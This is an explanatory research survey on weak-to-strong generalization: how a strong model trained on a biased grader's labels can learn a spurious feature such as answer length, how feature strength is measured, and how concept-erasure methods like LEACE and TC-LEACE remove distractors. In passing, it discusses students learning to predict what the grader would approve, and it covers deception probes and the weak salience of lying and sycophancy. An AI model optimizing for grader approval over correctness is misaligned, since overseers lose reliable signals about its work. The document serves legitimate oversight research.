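# Suppressing salient spurious features before training a strong model on weak labels

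## How weak labels can teach a strong model the wrong feature

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine-learning model trains on labels from a less capable source and ends up better at the task than that source. The source, called the weak supervisor, is a small model or a person. Its labels are called weak labels, and some of them are wrong. The capable model, called the strong student, has already learned a great deal from pretraining. Researchers study this setup mostly as a stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check.

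People collect labels to convey an intended concept, such as whether an answer is correct. But labels usually track other things too. If a grader tends to approve long answers, a student trained on the approvals can learn to detect long answers instead of correct ones. Length is then a distractor, a spurious feature that predicts the weak labels without being the intended concept. Some remedies try to make the distractor less prominent to the student, and whether they can work depends a good deal on how the distractor got into the labels.

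### The setup, and the hope behind it

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on true labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on the result. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The score they used is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

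PGR = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

Each term is performance on a test set with true labels. If the supervisor gets 60%, the perfectly supervised student 90% and the weakly supervised student 75%, PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered about a tenth of it. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets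 that left room for improvement.

Preference data have remained difficult to work with. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four older methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a score of only 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The researchers tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on a production-scale Claude model, but the gain was within the noise.

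The weak labels in these experiments contained whatever errors a small model happens to make. Nobody had planted a particular distractor or knew which ones were present. Burns and colleagues describe their setting as a hard debiasing problem in which the bias is unknown.

The hope is that a student can outperform its own labels because training on them draws out something it already has. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to identify that feature, not teach it. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the target feature down to a small subspace of the input, and show that the strong network then finds the exact direction with a number of examples that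 depends on the size of the subspace and not on the size of the whole input. Their proof also assumes that the supervisor has itself learned the target feature closely, which is an easier case than a grader who likes long answers.

### Salience

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong generalization is feasible when the concept is "internally salient" to the strong model. They don't define salience precisely, and they list a good definition among the open problems. But they do describe signs of it, such as when a prompt alone brings the concept out, or when a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the model's frozen internal activations) can detect it. For practical purposes, salience is how readily a given training method picks up a feature from a given pretrained model. Researchers have since begun to measure it under the name "feature strength".

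EleutherAI put the idea in Bayesian terms. Weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own rules of thumb than for the truth, because the rules of thumb fit the labels better. A student that learns the truth anyway must have started with a strong enough prior in that direction. But nothing guarantees that the prior favours the truth over every spurious feature, so the student may learn one of those instead.

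Training without labels can also raise salience. In the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, regardless of which ones people had preferred. Only then did they train it on weak labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20%, even though they gave the same extra step to the comparison model trained on ground-truth labels. They acknowledge that some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so a little outside knowledge may have leaked in. I think a more important limitation here is that PGR is an overall score, so it does not show which features became more salient. The extra training exposed the student to differences in both length and quality, and could have made either more salient.

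Distractors can be more salient than truth in practice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that elicit answers from a model without labels for the task, or with correct labels only for an easier task. When they asked for the factual correctness of political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On maths problems, they marked one of two solutions, chosen at random, as the one a character in the prompt agreed with. For most methods, this lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, compared with less than five for extra punctuation and less than two for a change of tense. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so the result concerns which features are already salient in these models and does not settle what a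 student would learn from weak labels.

Training can also fail because the intended concept is not salient enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun. A label-free method did no better than guessing, since pretraining does not teach models to associate the sun with quality. When a concept is barely salient, the model must learn it almost entirely from the labels, so errors in the labels matter more.

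### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student could learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, because its training rewards this. Burns and colleagues tested for this by measuring how often students agreed with the supervisor on examples the supervisor had labeled incorrectly. The students did copy some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

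That result was surprising and somewhat reassuring in 2023, but the same paper gives a reason not to rely on it. Small language models make odd mistakes that large models had no reason to learn. Future models, however, will train on enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. "What the grader would approve" may therefore be a highly salient feature for these models.

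Burns and colleagues ran smaller experiments that support this. In one, they flipped true labels until the accuracy matched that of a real weak model, varying only which labels they flipped. Students given the same share of wrong labels generalized very differently, so a supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students fitted the errors much faster than they fitted a weak model's errors. Students often kept improving throughout when the flips were random, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

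In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's opinion, which made the supervisor trivial to imitate. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, had raised PGR to around 0.8 on the original tasks, but in this test PGR reached only 0.046.

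### Confounded labels and systematic label errors

Confounded labels are correct labels on data where a distractor always or nearly always agrees with the intended concept, so they can teach a model the distractor instead. Suppose someone wants a classifier that tells code from prose, but all the code in the training set contains Spanish text and all the prose is English. A classifier that only distinguishes Spanish from English fits this data perfectly. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes this experiment, and the fine-tuned model did classify by language when tested on English code and Spanish prose.

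Systematic label errors are wrong labels that occur because the supervisor follows a distractor. For example, a tired grader makes these errors by judging answers on length, rejecting a correct two-line answer and accepting a wrong two-page one.

The difference matters because confounded data lack examples that separate the two features, while data with systematic errors may have many. In the Spanish code case, there are no examples on which language and code disagree, so adding some correctly labeled English code removes the ambiguity. The tired grader may already have seen thousands of short correct answers, which could separate length from correctness, but labeled them incorrectly. Collecting more labels from the same grader reinforces the wrong rule in the student.

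Both problems can occur together. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a supervisor that is trained on imbalanced data and then labels a pool that may be imbalanced to a different degree. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models from human preferences, makes a related distinction between labels that correct a biased model and annotators' labels that carry the bias themselves. Most published tests of methods for suppressing spurious features use correct labels on confounded data, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a method will work for a student whose supervisor has the bias.

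### A grader who likes long answers

A small example makes the difference concrete. Answers are either correct or wrong, and either long or short, and all four kinds are equally common. A grader approves them at these rates:

| Kind of answer | Grader approves | Likelier label | Is that label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 95% | approve | yes |
| Correct, short | 40% | reject | no |
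| Wrong, long | 60% | approve | no |
| Wrong, short | 5% | reject | yes |

The grader is much more likely to mark a correct answer as correct than a wrong answer of the same length. But averaged over the four kinds of answer, its labels match correctness 67.5% of the time and length 77.5% of the time.

A student that can see both features and has enough data will learn the approval rates. If it predicts the likelier label for each kind of answer, it approves every long answer and rejects every short one. It is then right about correctness 50% of the time, which is no better than chance and worse than the grader's 67.5%. If a student trained on true labels would get everything right, PGR is (50 − 67.5) / (100 − 67.5), or about −0.54.

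If the student cannot see length, it can only distinguish correct answers, which the grader approves 67.5% of the time, from wrong ones, which the grader approves 32.5% of the time. The more likely label is the right one in both cases, so the student follows correctness every time. PGR is then 1, even though the labels and their errors are the same as before.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Write *c* for correctness and *l* for length, each +1 or −1, and score an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1. The grader's average label is then exactly

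0.35*c* + 0.55*l*

The student's prediction is the sign of that sum, which length determines because 0.55 is larger than 0.35. Without the length term, the prediction would depend on correctness as long as its coefficient is above zero. If the grader could not judge correctness at all, removing length would leave the student nothing to learn from.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) generalizes this point. When a student fits the best linear function of its features under squared loss, its error is the part of the true target it cannot represent plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the supervisors' large error. Suppressing a distractor leaves the student unable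 to represent some of the supervisor's error. But if the intended concept partly depends on the removed feature, suppression also increases the part of the target that the student cannot represent.

The perfect score in the grading example depends on the four kinds being equally common. Suppose instead that 85% of correct answers are short and 85% of wrong answers are long, with the grader's habits unchanged. The grader now approves about 48% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. A student that cannot see length would learn to reject every correct answer and approve every wrong one, because length still affects the labels.

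Balancing the data doesn't help in the original case either, because those data were already balanced. If the training set were confounded, with only correct long answers and wrong short ones, all properly labelled, then adding properly labelled correct short answers and wrong long ones would fix the problem. In the original case, the training set already includes both of these kinds, but the grader mislabels most of them.

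The grader's bias toward longer replies is realistic in direction but exaggerated in size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model told to prefer longer replies matched about 57% of human choices in two large preference datasets, compared with 77.5% here. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the replies people chose were on average only 16 characters longer than the ones they rejected (956 against 940). Trained models can still favor such features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of them, including verbosity, correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

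A modest bias can also be enough, because the outcome in the example depends on which coefficient is larger, and the coefficient on correctness depends on how well the grader can judge the work. A slight preference for longer answers does no harm on easy questions. As questions become too hard for the grader, the coefficient on correctness shrinks towards zero while the one on length presumably stays the same, so at some point the length coefficient is larger. Weak-to-strong training is meant for questions that are too hard for the grader. *One Bias After Another* (2026), on the biases of reward models, sets a narrower aim than making a model indifferent to length, which is that length should not affect the reward between equally correct answers.

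### Where one can intervene

An engineer can break the link between the grader's preferences and the student's rule in four places. One is the representation, the internal activations that the student computes from an answer. If the engineer edits these so that a classifier cannot read length from them, the student has no length feature to associate with the 0.55. But full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, and the answer's length is still present in the text, so the student may learn to compute it again. Another place is therefore the fine-tuning process, where the engineer can block changes that would make the student more sensitive to length.

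Another option is to let the student learn both features and then refit only its last layer, which sets how much each feature counts towards the prediction. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on weak labels made the true concept easier for a linear probe to read, which hints that this could work. But if the last layer is refit on the same grader's labels, the weights will be 0.35 and 0.55 again. The remaining option is to change the data, by choosing which answers go into training, how much each one counts, and whether anyone corrects the labels on the short correct answers and the long wrong ones.

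## Predicting which feature a trained model will follow

Before deciding what to suppress, an engineer needs to know which features the student is likely to pick up. The Spanish-code experiment suggests training a model on confounded labels, then testing it on examples where the two features conflict. The feature it follows is the more salient one, at least for that model and that training method. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) used ambiguous data of this kind to test whether RoBERTa, an early language model, follows surface features or grammatical ones. Pretraining could lead the model to follow grammatical features, but this took a great deal of text.

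The Spanish-code result comes from a 2026 study of feature strength that ran the same test on hundreds of pairs. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did part of the work.

### Thirty-seven features, two at a time

Each of the 37 features has two values. Some concern surface or style, such as whether a passage contains code, hedges its claims or is in Spanish. Others are about structure or content, such as whether the passage tells a story, gives harmful advice or goes along with a user's mistake (sycophancy). The rest are planted marks, such as the word "walnut" inserted once or the whole text in capitals.

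The researchers paired 37 features and could produce passages with all four combinations of values for 663 of the 666 pairs. They trained on two combinations, for example Spanish code against English prose, and kept the other two for testing. Then they reversed the correlation and trained again, on English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended values. The labels were confounded, but they were correct whichever feature one took to be the intended concept.

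The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and compared full fine-tuning with linear probes. The fine-tuned model received a passage and a neutral question asking whether it belonged to category X or Y. One probe used the model's activations averaged over the whole passage, and another used only the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.

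To score a contest, the researchers took the log-odds with which the classifier followed feature A over feature B and averaged them over the two held-out combinations. The unit is the nat, and a margin of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. They then looked for one number *s* per feature such that

margin of A over B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Only the gap between two features' strengths matters, as with chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. A feature with strength 8 should beat one with strength 5 by about 3 nats.

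One strength score per feature is nearly enough to predict which of two features a model will follow. The researchers left out each pair of features in turn, refitted the scores on the remaining pairs, and predicted the result for the omitted pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The ranking is also close to transitive. When models followed A over B and B over C, they followed A over C 98.4% of the time under fine-tuning and 99.7% under probing, compared with 50% by chance. Accidental differences in passage length predicted which feature the model followed only 53% of the time, so length does not explain the ranking.

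### Where lying ranks

Leetspeak (writing "3" for "e" and so on) and language are among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI are among the weakest. In the study, a passage counts as lying if it states at least one clearly false claim as fact, whatever the writer's intent, so lying is the closest of the 37 features to the correctness that a grader is supposed to reward.

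Making the lies more blatant had less effect than one might expect. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the test passage said in a flat voice that Emperor Neptune VII had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the ocean tides. Every sentence was false, but the classifier still followed the tone, by a margin of 5.6 nats. Across the features whose intensity the researchers could raise, intensifying the losing feature moved fine-tuned models about 3.7 nats towards it, which flipped 58% of near-ties but no decisive contests. Probes moved by 0.22 nats, and the outcome changed in only one of 663 probe contests.

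A weak feature may still be present in the model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. Using labels from the new settings, it found 8 to 15 directions in the activations that carried nearly all the signal a probe needed in those settings. But selecting the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all of them. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes deception probes that often fire on things that merely resemble deception, such as sarcasm or a model reciting a deceptive line as an actor would.

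The ranking carries over between models fairly well. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings for four other models, from three families and up to 32 billion parameters, had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. Reward models followed the same ranking when quality and style were correlated in the preference data. With the newer Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features gained strength under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, though most stayed weak. Results from a small model may therefore understate how strong the lying feature would be in a large one.

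The researchers are about 80% confident that the overall story is right, but they think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. They spot-checked that the code reproduced the headline numbers but did not review it in detail. Their biggest worry is the pipeline that generated the passages. Results from other models do little to ease this worry, because a flaw in the passages would affect every model trained on them.

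### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

A feature's strength depends on the training method. Across the 37 features, the fine-tuning and probe rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.63, and they differed most on the planted marks and the safety-related features.

For probes, a simple measurement predicts strength well: how far the feature moves the model's average activations. A short derivation shows why. Suppose that a passage's average activation is a baseline, plus or minus a vector *u* for the first feature, plus or minus a vector *v* for the second. The two training classes then sit at *u* + *v* and −*u* − *v* from the baseline, and a strongly regularized probe points roughly from one to the other, along *u* + *v*. A test passage with the first feature but not the second sits at *u* − *v*, so its score is

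(*u* − *v*) · (*u* + *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|²

The probe follows the feature with the longer vector. The margin is also a difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature, as the Elo-like score requires. Reversing the correlation swaps the two brackets and leaves the product unchanged.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from how regularization penalizes large weights. To change a probe's score by 1, a feature that moves the activations by 10 units needs a weight of 0.1, and a feature that moves them by 1 unit needs a weight of 1. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is a hundred times as large for the smaller feature, regardless of which feature is the intended concept.

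Activation size is a much poorer guide to fine-tuning, especially for planted marks. A single "walnut" barely changes the average activation over a whole passage, but a network that can adjust its attention can learn to detect the word. The researchers offer roughly this explanation as an intuition and say they could not identify the cause. Activation size measured at the last token before the answer has a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the passage average.

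Theory gives some reason to expect a gap between probing and fine-tuning. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple network that can be solved mathematically. Depending on the scale of the network's initial weights, fine-tuning either leaves the pretrained features nearly fixed or continues to reshape them. A probe always leaves them fixed. Their model has no distractor, so it doesn't predict which feature a fine-tuned network would follow.

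### Naming the intended feature

The neutral question about categories X and Y doesn't specify what the labels are for. In another set of runs, the researchers included this information in the prompt. For example, they asked the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 cases, including most of those where that feature had been losing. Models followed some of the strongest features less when the prompt named them, perhaps because those features had little left to gain. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even for lying.

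The researchers put the instruction before the passage so that the model could take it into account while reading, but the probe results and the activations on the passage hardly changed. Naming a feature seems to change how the model answers but not how it represents the text.

For someone who has to fine-tune on confounded data, this remedy takes very little effort. It is less clear whether it would still work if some labels were wrong. In these contests, the instruction was consistent with every label. If the labels came from a grader who likes long answers, a prompt that asked for correctness would contradict many of them, and training would reward the student for ignoring the prompt.

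### When the ranking fails

In fine-tuning, reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changes which one the model follows, so strength alone doesn't determine the outcome. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it followed confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model followed when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with parenthetical asides. This tends to happen when the two features overlap in the model's activations, but some overlapping pairs don't show the effect, and the researchers found no rule that explains the difference.

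The outcome is also unstable when two features are similar in strength. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same answer to nearly every passage and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed. When the researchers extended the test from two correlated features to six, the agreement between probes and fine-tuning partly broke down. This last exception may matter the most, because real preference data contain far more than two correlated features.

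### Extractability and evidence

An earlier paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), deals with data in which the features sometimes disagree. Its motivating example is BERT, another early language model. After fine-tuning, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". It apparently relied on the two sentences having the same words, even though probes could read who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy.

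Their explanation has two parts, extractability and evidence. Extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature, starting from the pretrained model. They measured it by training a classifier on successively larger blocks of examples and adding up the bits needed to encode each new block's labels given what the classifier had already learned. A feature that the classifier learns quickly requires few bits. Evidence is the share of training examples that contain the distractor without the intended concept and whose labels correctly follow the concept.

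They tested this on 20 pairs of features in grammar tasks. In one pair, the intended concept was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the distractor was sentence length. All labels were correct. For each pair, they raised the share of counterexamples from zero to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect. The easier the intended concept was to extract relative to the distractor, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the concept was easier to extract than the distractor, models learned it without any counterexamples.

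Lovering and colleagues call their method of measuring extractability probing, but they let training change all of the model's weights. Their measure is therefore closer to fine-tuning than to a frozen linear probe, and their correlations do not show how well a frozen probe would have predicted the same behaviour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same distinction, using the terms availability and predictivity, and studies how much models rely on a more available feature that predicts the labels less well.

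In the 2026 study, the researchers also added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. This moved nearly every contest 10 to 20 nats in that feature's favour, and in 69% of cases the classifier then got the remaining combination right as well. The intervention failed systematically once the original gap exceeded about 12.7 nats, mostly when the intended concept was a safety-related behaviour such as lying. When the researchers added scattered counterexamples instead, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their fraction of the training data.

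Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, asked whether the same two factors matter when a model learns from rewards. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if a target feature was present in the prompt and negatively if it was absent. In training, a distractor was present whenever the target was. The model learned the easiest targets without any counterexamples, which were prompts containing the distractor but not the target. Progressively harder targets needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the prompts.

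Those thresholds come from prompts that contained only the distractor. On prompts that contained only the target, which never occurred in training, more evidence clearly helped in one task and gave mixed results in the others. In the hardest task, a high share of counterexamples led the model to write negative text regardless of the prompt. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy, so their results describe only successful training.

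Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown extractability to be a cause. Yang and Park (2026) provide related causal evidence in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one on a new geometry task. Pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Training two poor models to match a good model's internal representation raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to match its outputs did not help. So the representation affects what fine-tuning learns, although this was a synthetic task with no distractor. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning only partly predicted which models would do well, as the tenth of the models it ranked highest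 included only 7 of the 15 that did.

### Using a ranking

Practitioners can test each suspected distractor against the intended concept in experiments like these. The tests should use the training method planned for the student, since a feature that has little effect on a probe may dominate under fine-tuning. If the model follows the distractor much more often than the concept, a few counterexamples may not be enough to change that. Several training runs are needed when the two are nearly tied, because a single run could produce either result.

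The contest requires passages in which the distractor and the intended concept disagree, and someone has to know which is which. That is easy for Spanish and code, but nobody can do it reliably for answers too difficult for the supervisor to judge. The test would then have to use easier questions, in the hope that the ranking carries over to harder ones. A ranking also covers only the features that someone thought to include, and if the strongest is suppressed, the model may just follow the next strongest.

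The bigger gap is that the 2026 study does not show how many systematically wrong labels it would take to make a model follow the distractor instead of the intended concept, for a given difference in strength between the two. Training on confounded data shows which feature a model prefers when both fit the labels equally well. Systematic label errors are evidence for the distractor, so a student may follow the distractor even if it would have followed the intended concept on confounded data. One could measure this effect by adding the two missing combinations, in which the features disagree, to the training data, labelling a growing share of them by the distractor, and recording when the model switches.

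## Erasing a distractor from a frozen representation

If a student readily follows length when length and correctness conflict, an engineer can try to remove length from its activations before training on weak labels. The engineer freezes the pretrained network, edits its activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict length from them, and trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations. Researchers developed this editing step, called concept erasure, mostly for fairness and privacy, for example to stop a program that screens CVs from using the applicant's gender. Nearly all published tests train the final classifier on correct labels.

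### From repeated projection to a formula

Early methods trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the unwanted concept from the representation while training the main network to make it fail. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg showed that a newly trained adversary could often still recover the concept. Researchers then settled for preventing linear classifiers from recovering it, a smaller goal that they could check.

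Iterative nullspace projection (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the direction the classifier uses from the representation. A new classifier can usually still predict the concept from another direction, so the procedure repeats until classifiers do no better than guessing. Each round also discards some information unrelated to the concept. Later methods learned the projection through an adversarial game (RLACE, 2022) or computed it from covariances (spectral attribute removal, or SAL, 2023).

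In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest edit to a representation that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept. They compared it with nullspace projection by removing part of speech, which has 18 values, from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left classifiers able to do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

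### When linear prediction is impossible

Let *X* be the representation and *Z* the value of the distractor. Belrose and colleagues proved that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of *Z* from *X* has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. This is linear guardedness.
- The average of *X* is the same for every value of *Z*.
- Every coordinate of *X* has zero covariance with *Z*.

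Equal averages are enough when the loss is convex. A linear predictor's average loss on the long answers is then at least its loss at the average of their representations, and the same holds for the short answers. If the two averages coincide, the predictor gives the same output at both, so it can do no better than a predictor that always gives that output. Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear predictor can use the difference to lower its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers.

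This turns a claim about every possible linear classifier into a condition on averages that an engineer can compute. Many edits satisfy it, though, including setting the whole representation to zero. LEACE is the edit that also changes the representation least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and rotates the activations so that they have equal variance in all directions. P then picks out the part of the whitened activations that covaries with the distractor, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from *x* removes only that part.

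Whitening matters because coordinates can be correlated. In an example from the LEACE paper, one coordinate is unrelated to the concept and a second is the sum of the first and the concept. Deleting the second coordinate erases the concept, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which also fully erases the concept but halves the change. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the common shortcut of projecting out the difference between the two class averages is the same as LEACE if the activations are already white and centred. The activations in the example are not white, and the shortcut just deletes the second coordinate.

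To fit LEACE, the engineer needs a sample of inputs labeled for the distractor. LEACE doesn't use labels for the intended concept, so a biased grader cannot corrupt the eraser. A program can label length by counting words, but labeling flattery or a confident tone would require annotators or another model. Random mistakes in those labels do little harm if the sample is large, because they shrink the covariance with the distractor without changing its direction, and LEACE uses only the direction. Systematic mistakes would change the direction, so LEACE would remove something other than the distractor.

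Once fitted, LEACE applies the same transformation to every new input and needs no further labels. The paper also gives an oracle version, which makes a still smaller edit but needs the distractor's value for each input. It regresses the activations on the distractor and keeps the residual:

*x*′ = *x* − Cov(*X*, *Z*) Var(*Z*)⁻¹ (*z* − average of *Z*)

### Two features with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, *y* for correctness and *s* for length, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their correlation is 0.8, so they agree in 90% of cases. The best linear predictions of *y* and *s* from *s* are 0.8*s* and *s*. LEACE subtracts these from the two coordinates, leaving (*y* − 0.8*s*, 0). The oracle version gives the same answer here because the representation contains *s* exactly.

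| *y* | *s* | Share of cases | *y* − 0.8*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | +0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | +1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.8 |

The remaining number averages zero for both long and short answers, as the theorem requires. Its sign still gives *y* in all four rows, but its variance has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Where *y* and *s* agree, its distance from zero has fallen from 1 to 0.2.

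Length is also still recoverable. For an answer known to be correct, the number is either 0.2 or 1.8, depending on the answer's length. A nonlinear rule can recover length even when correctness is unknown, because the sign of the number gives *y* and its size shows whether *s* agrees with *y*.

Even the linear rule that positive numbers are long answers is right 90% of the time, because the sign gives *y* and *y* usually agrees with *s*. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy. A logistic regression trained to predict length would output a constant, because the rare cases at 1.8 exactly cancel the common ones at 0.2. A linear probe's failure to predict length is therefore weaker evidence that length has been removed than it seems.

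The smaller margin is harmless in this example only because the coordinates are exact. Suppose instead that the correctness coordinate includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign is then right about 98% of the time before erasure and about 69% after. After erasure, the sign is almost always right where the distractor *s* disagrees with *y*, but it is right only about 66% of the time where they agree, which is the majority of cases.

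### Two kinds of guardedness that conflict

An engineer might want the student's score not to depend on length among correct answers or among wrong ones, even if longer answers score higher overall because more of them are correct. This is called task-conditional guardedness, and it means that within each class of the task, no linear predictor can predict the distractor better than a constant can. *One Bias After Another* has a similar aim for reward models. LEACE instead enforces guardedness over the whole population.

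He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that a representation cannot have both properties if task and distractor are associated and a linear signal for the task survives. Suppose that a linear score averages *g*₁ on correct answers and *g*₀ on wrong ones, whatever their length. Let β be the share of long answers that are correct minus the share of short answers that are. The average score of long answers then exceeds that of short answers by

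β(*g*₁ − *g*₀)

Guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, *g*₁ must equal *g*₀, so the score carries no information about correctness. A score that tracks correctness must therefore violate the assumption by varying with length among equally correct answers.

In the two-coordinate example, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Correct answers would raise the average score of long answers, so LEACE offsets this by subtracting 0.8 from every long answer and adding 0.8 to every short one, which leaves length readable among the correct answers. A more thorough global eraser would have the same problem. He et al. show that a representation with any information about a task associated with the distractor must still reveal the distractor within at least one task class, even if the representation is statistically independent of the distractor, which also rules out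 nonlinear prediction.

They therefore propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It measures the covariance between activations and the distractor separately within each task class, then removes only the directions in which they covary. In the two-coordinate example, *y* is constant within a class, so only *s* itself covaries with *s* there. TC-LEACE leaves (*y*, 0.8*y*), which keeps all the information about correctness and adds no further information about length. Fitting TC-LEACE requires a sample labeled for both the distractor and the intended concept, but new inputs need no labels.

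### Chest tubes and face attributes

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Experts had marked both on the images, so the labels were correct, but the association was strong enough for a classifier to rely on tubes.

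The activations came from RAD-DINO, an image model pretrained on chest X-rays. The results below are AUROCs, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
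| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of linear and neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE had roughly the same effect on the X-rays as on the two coordinates. Before erasure, the linear classifier separated treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition better than it separated untreated ones (0.949 against 0.886). After LEACE, it separated the treated cases worse, at 0.614 against 0.808 for the untreated ones. A student would then make new errors on the cases that used to be easy. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's drop in performance.

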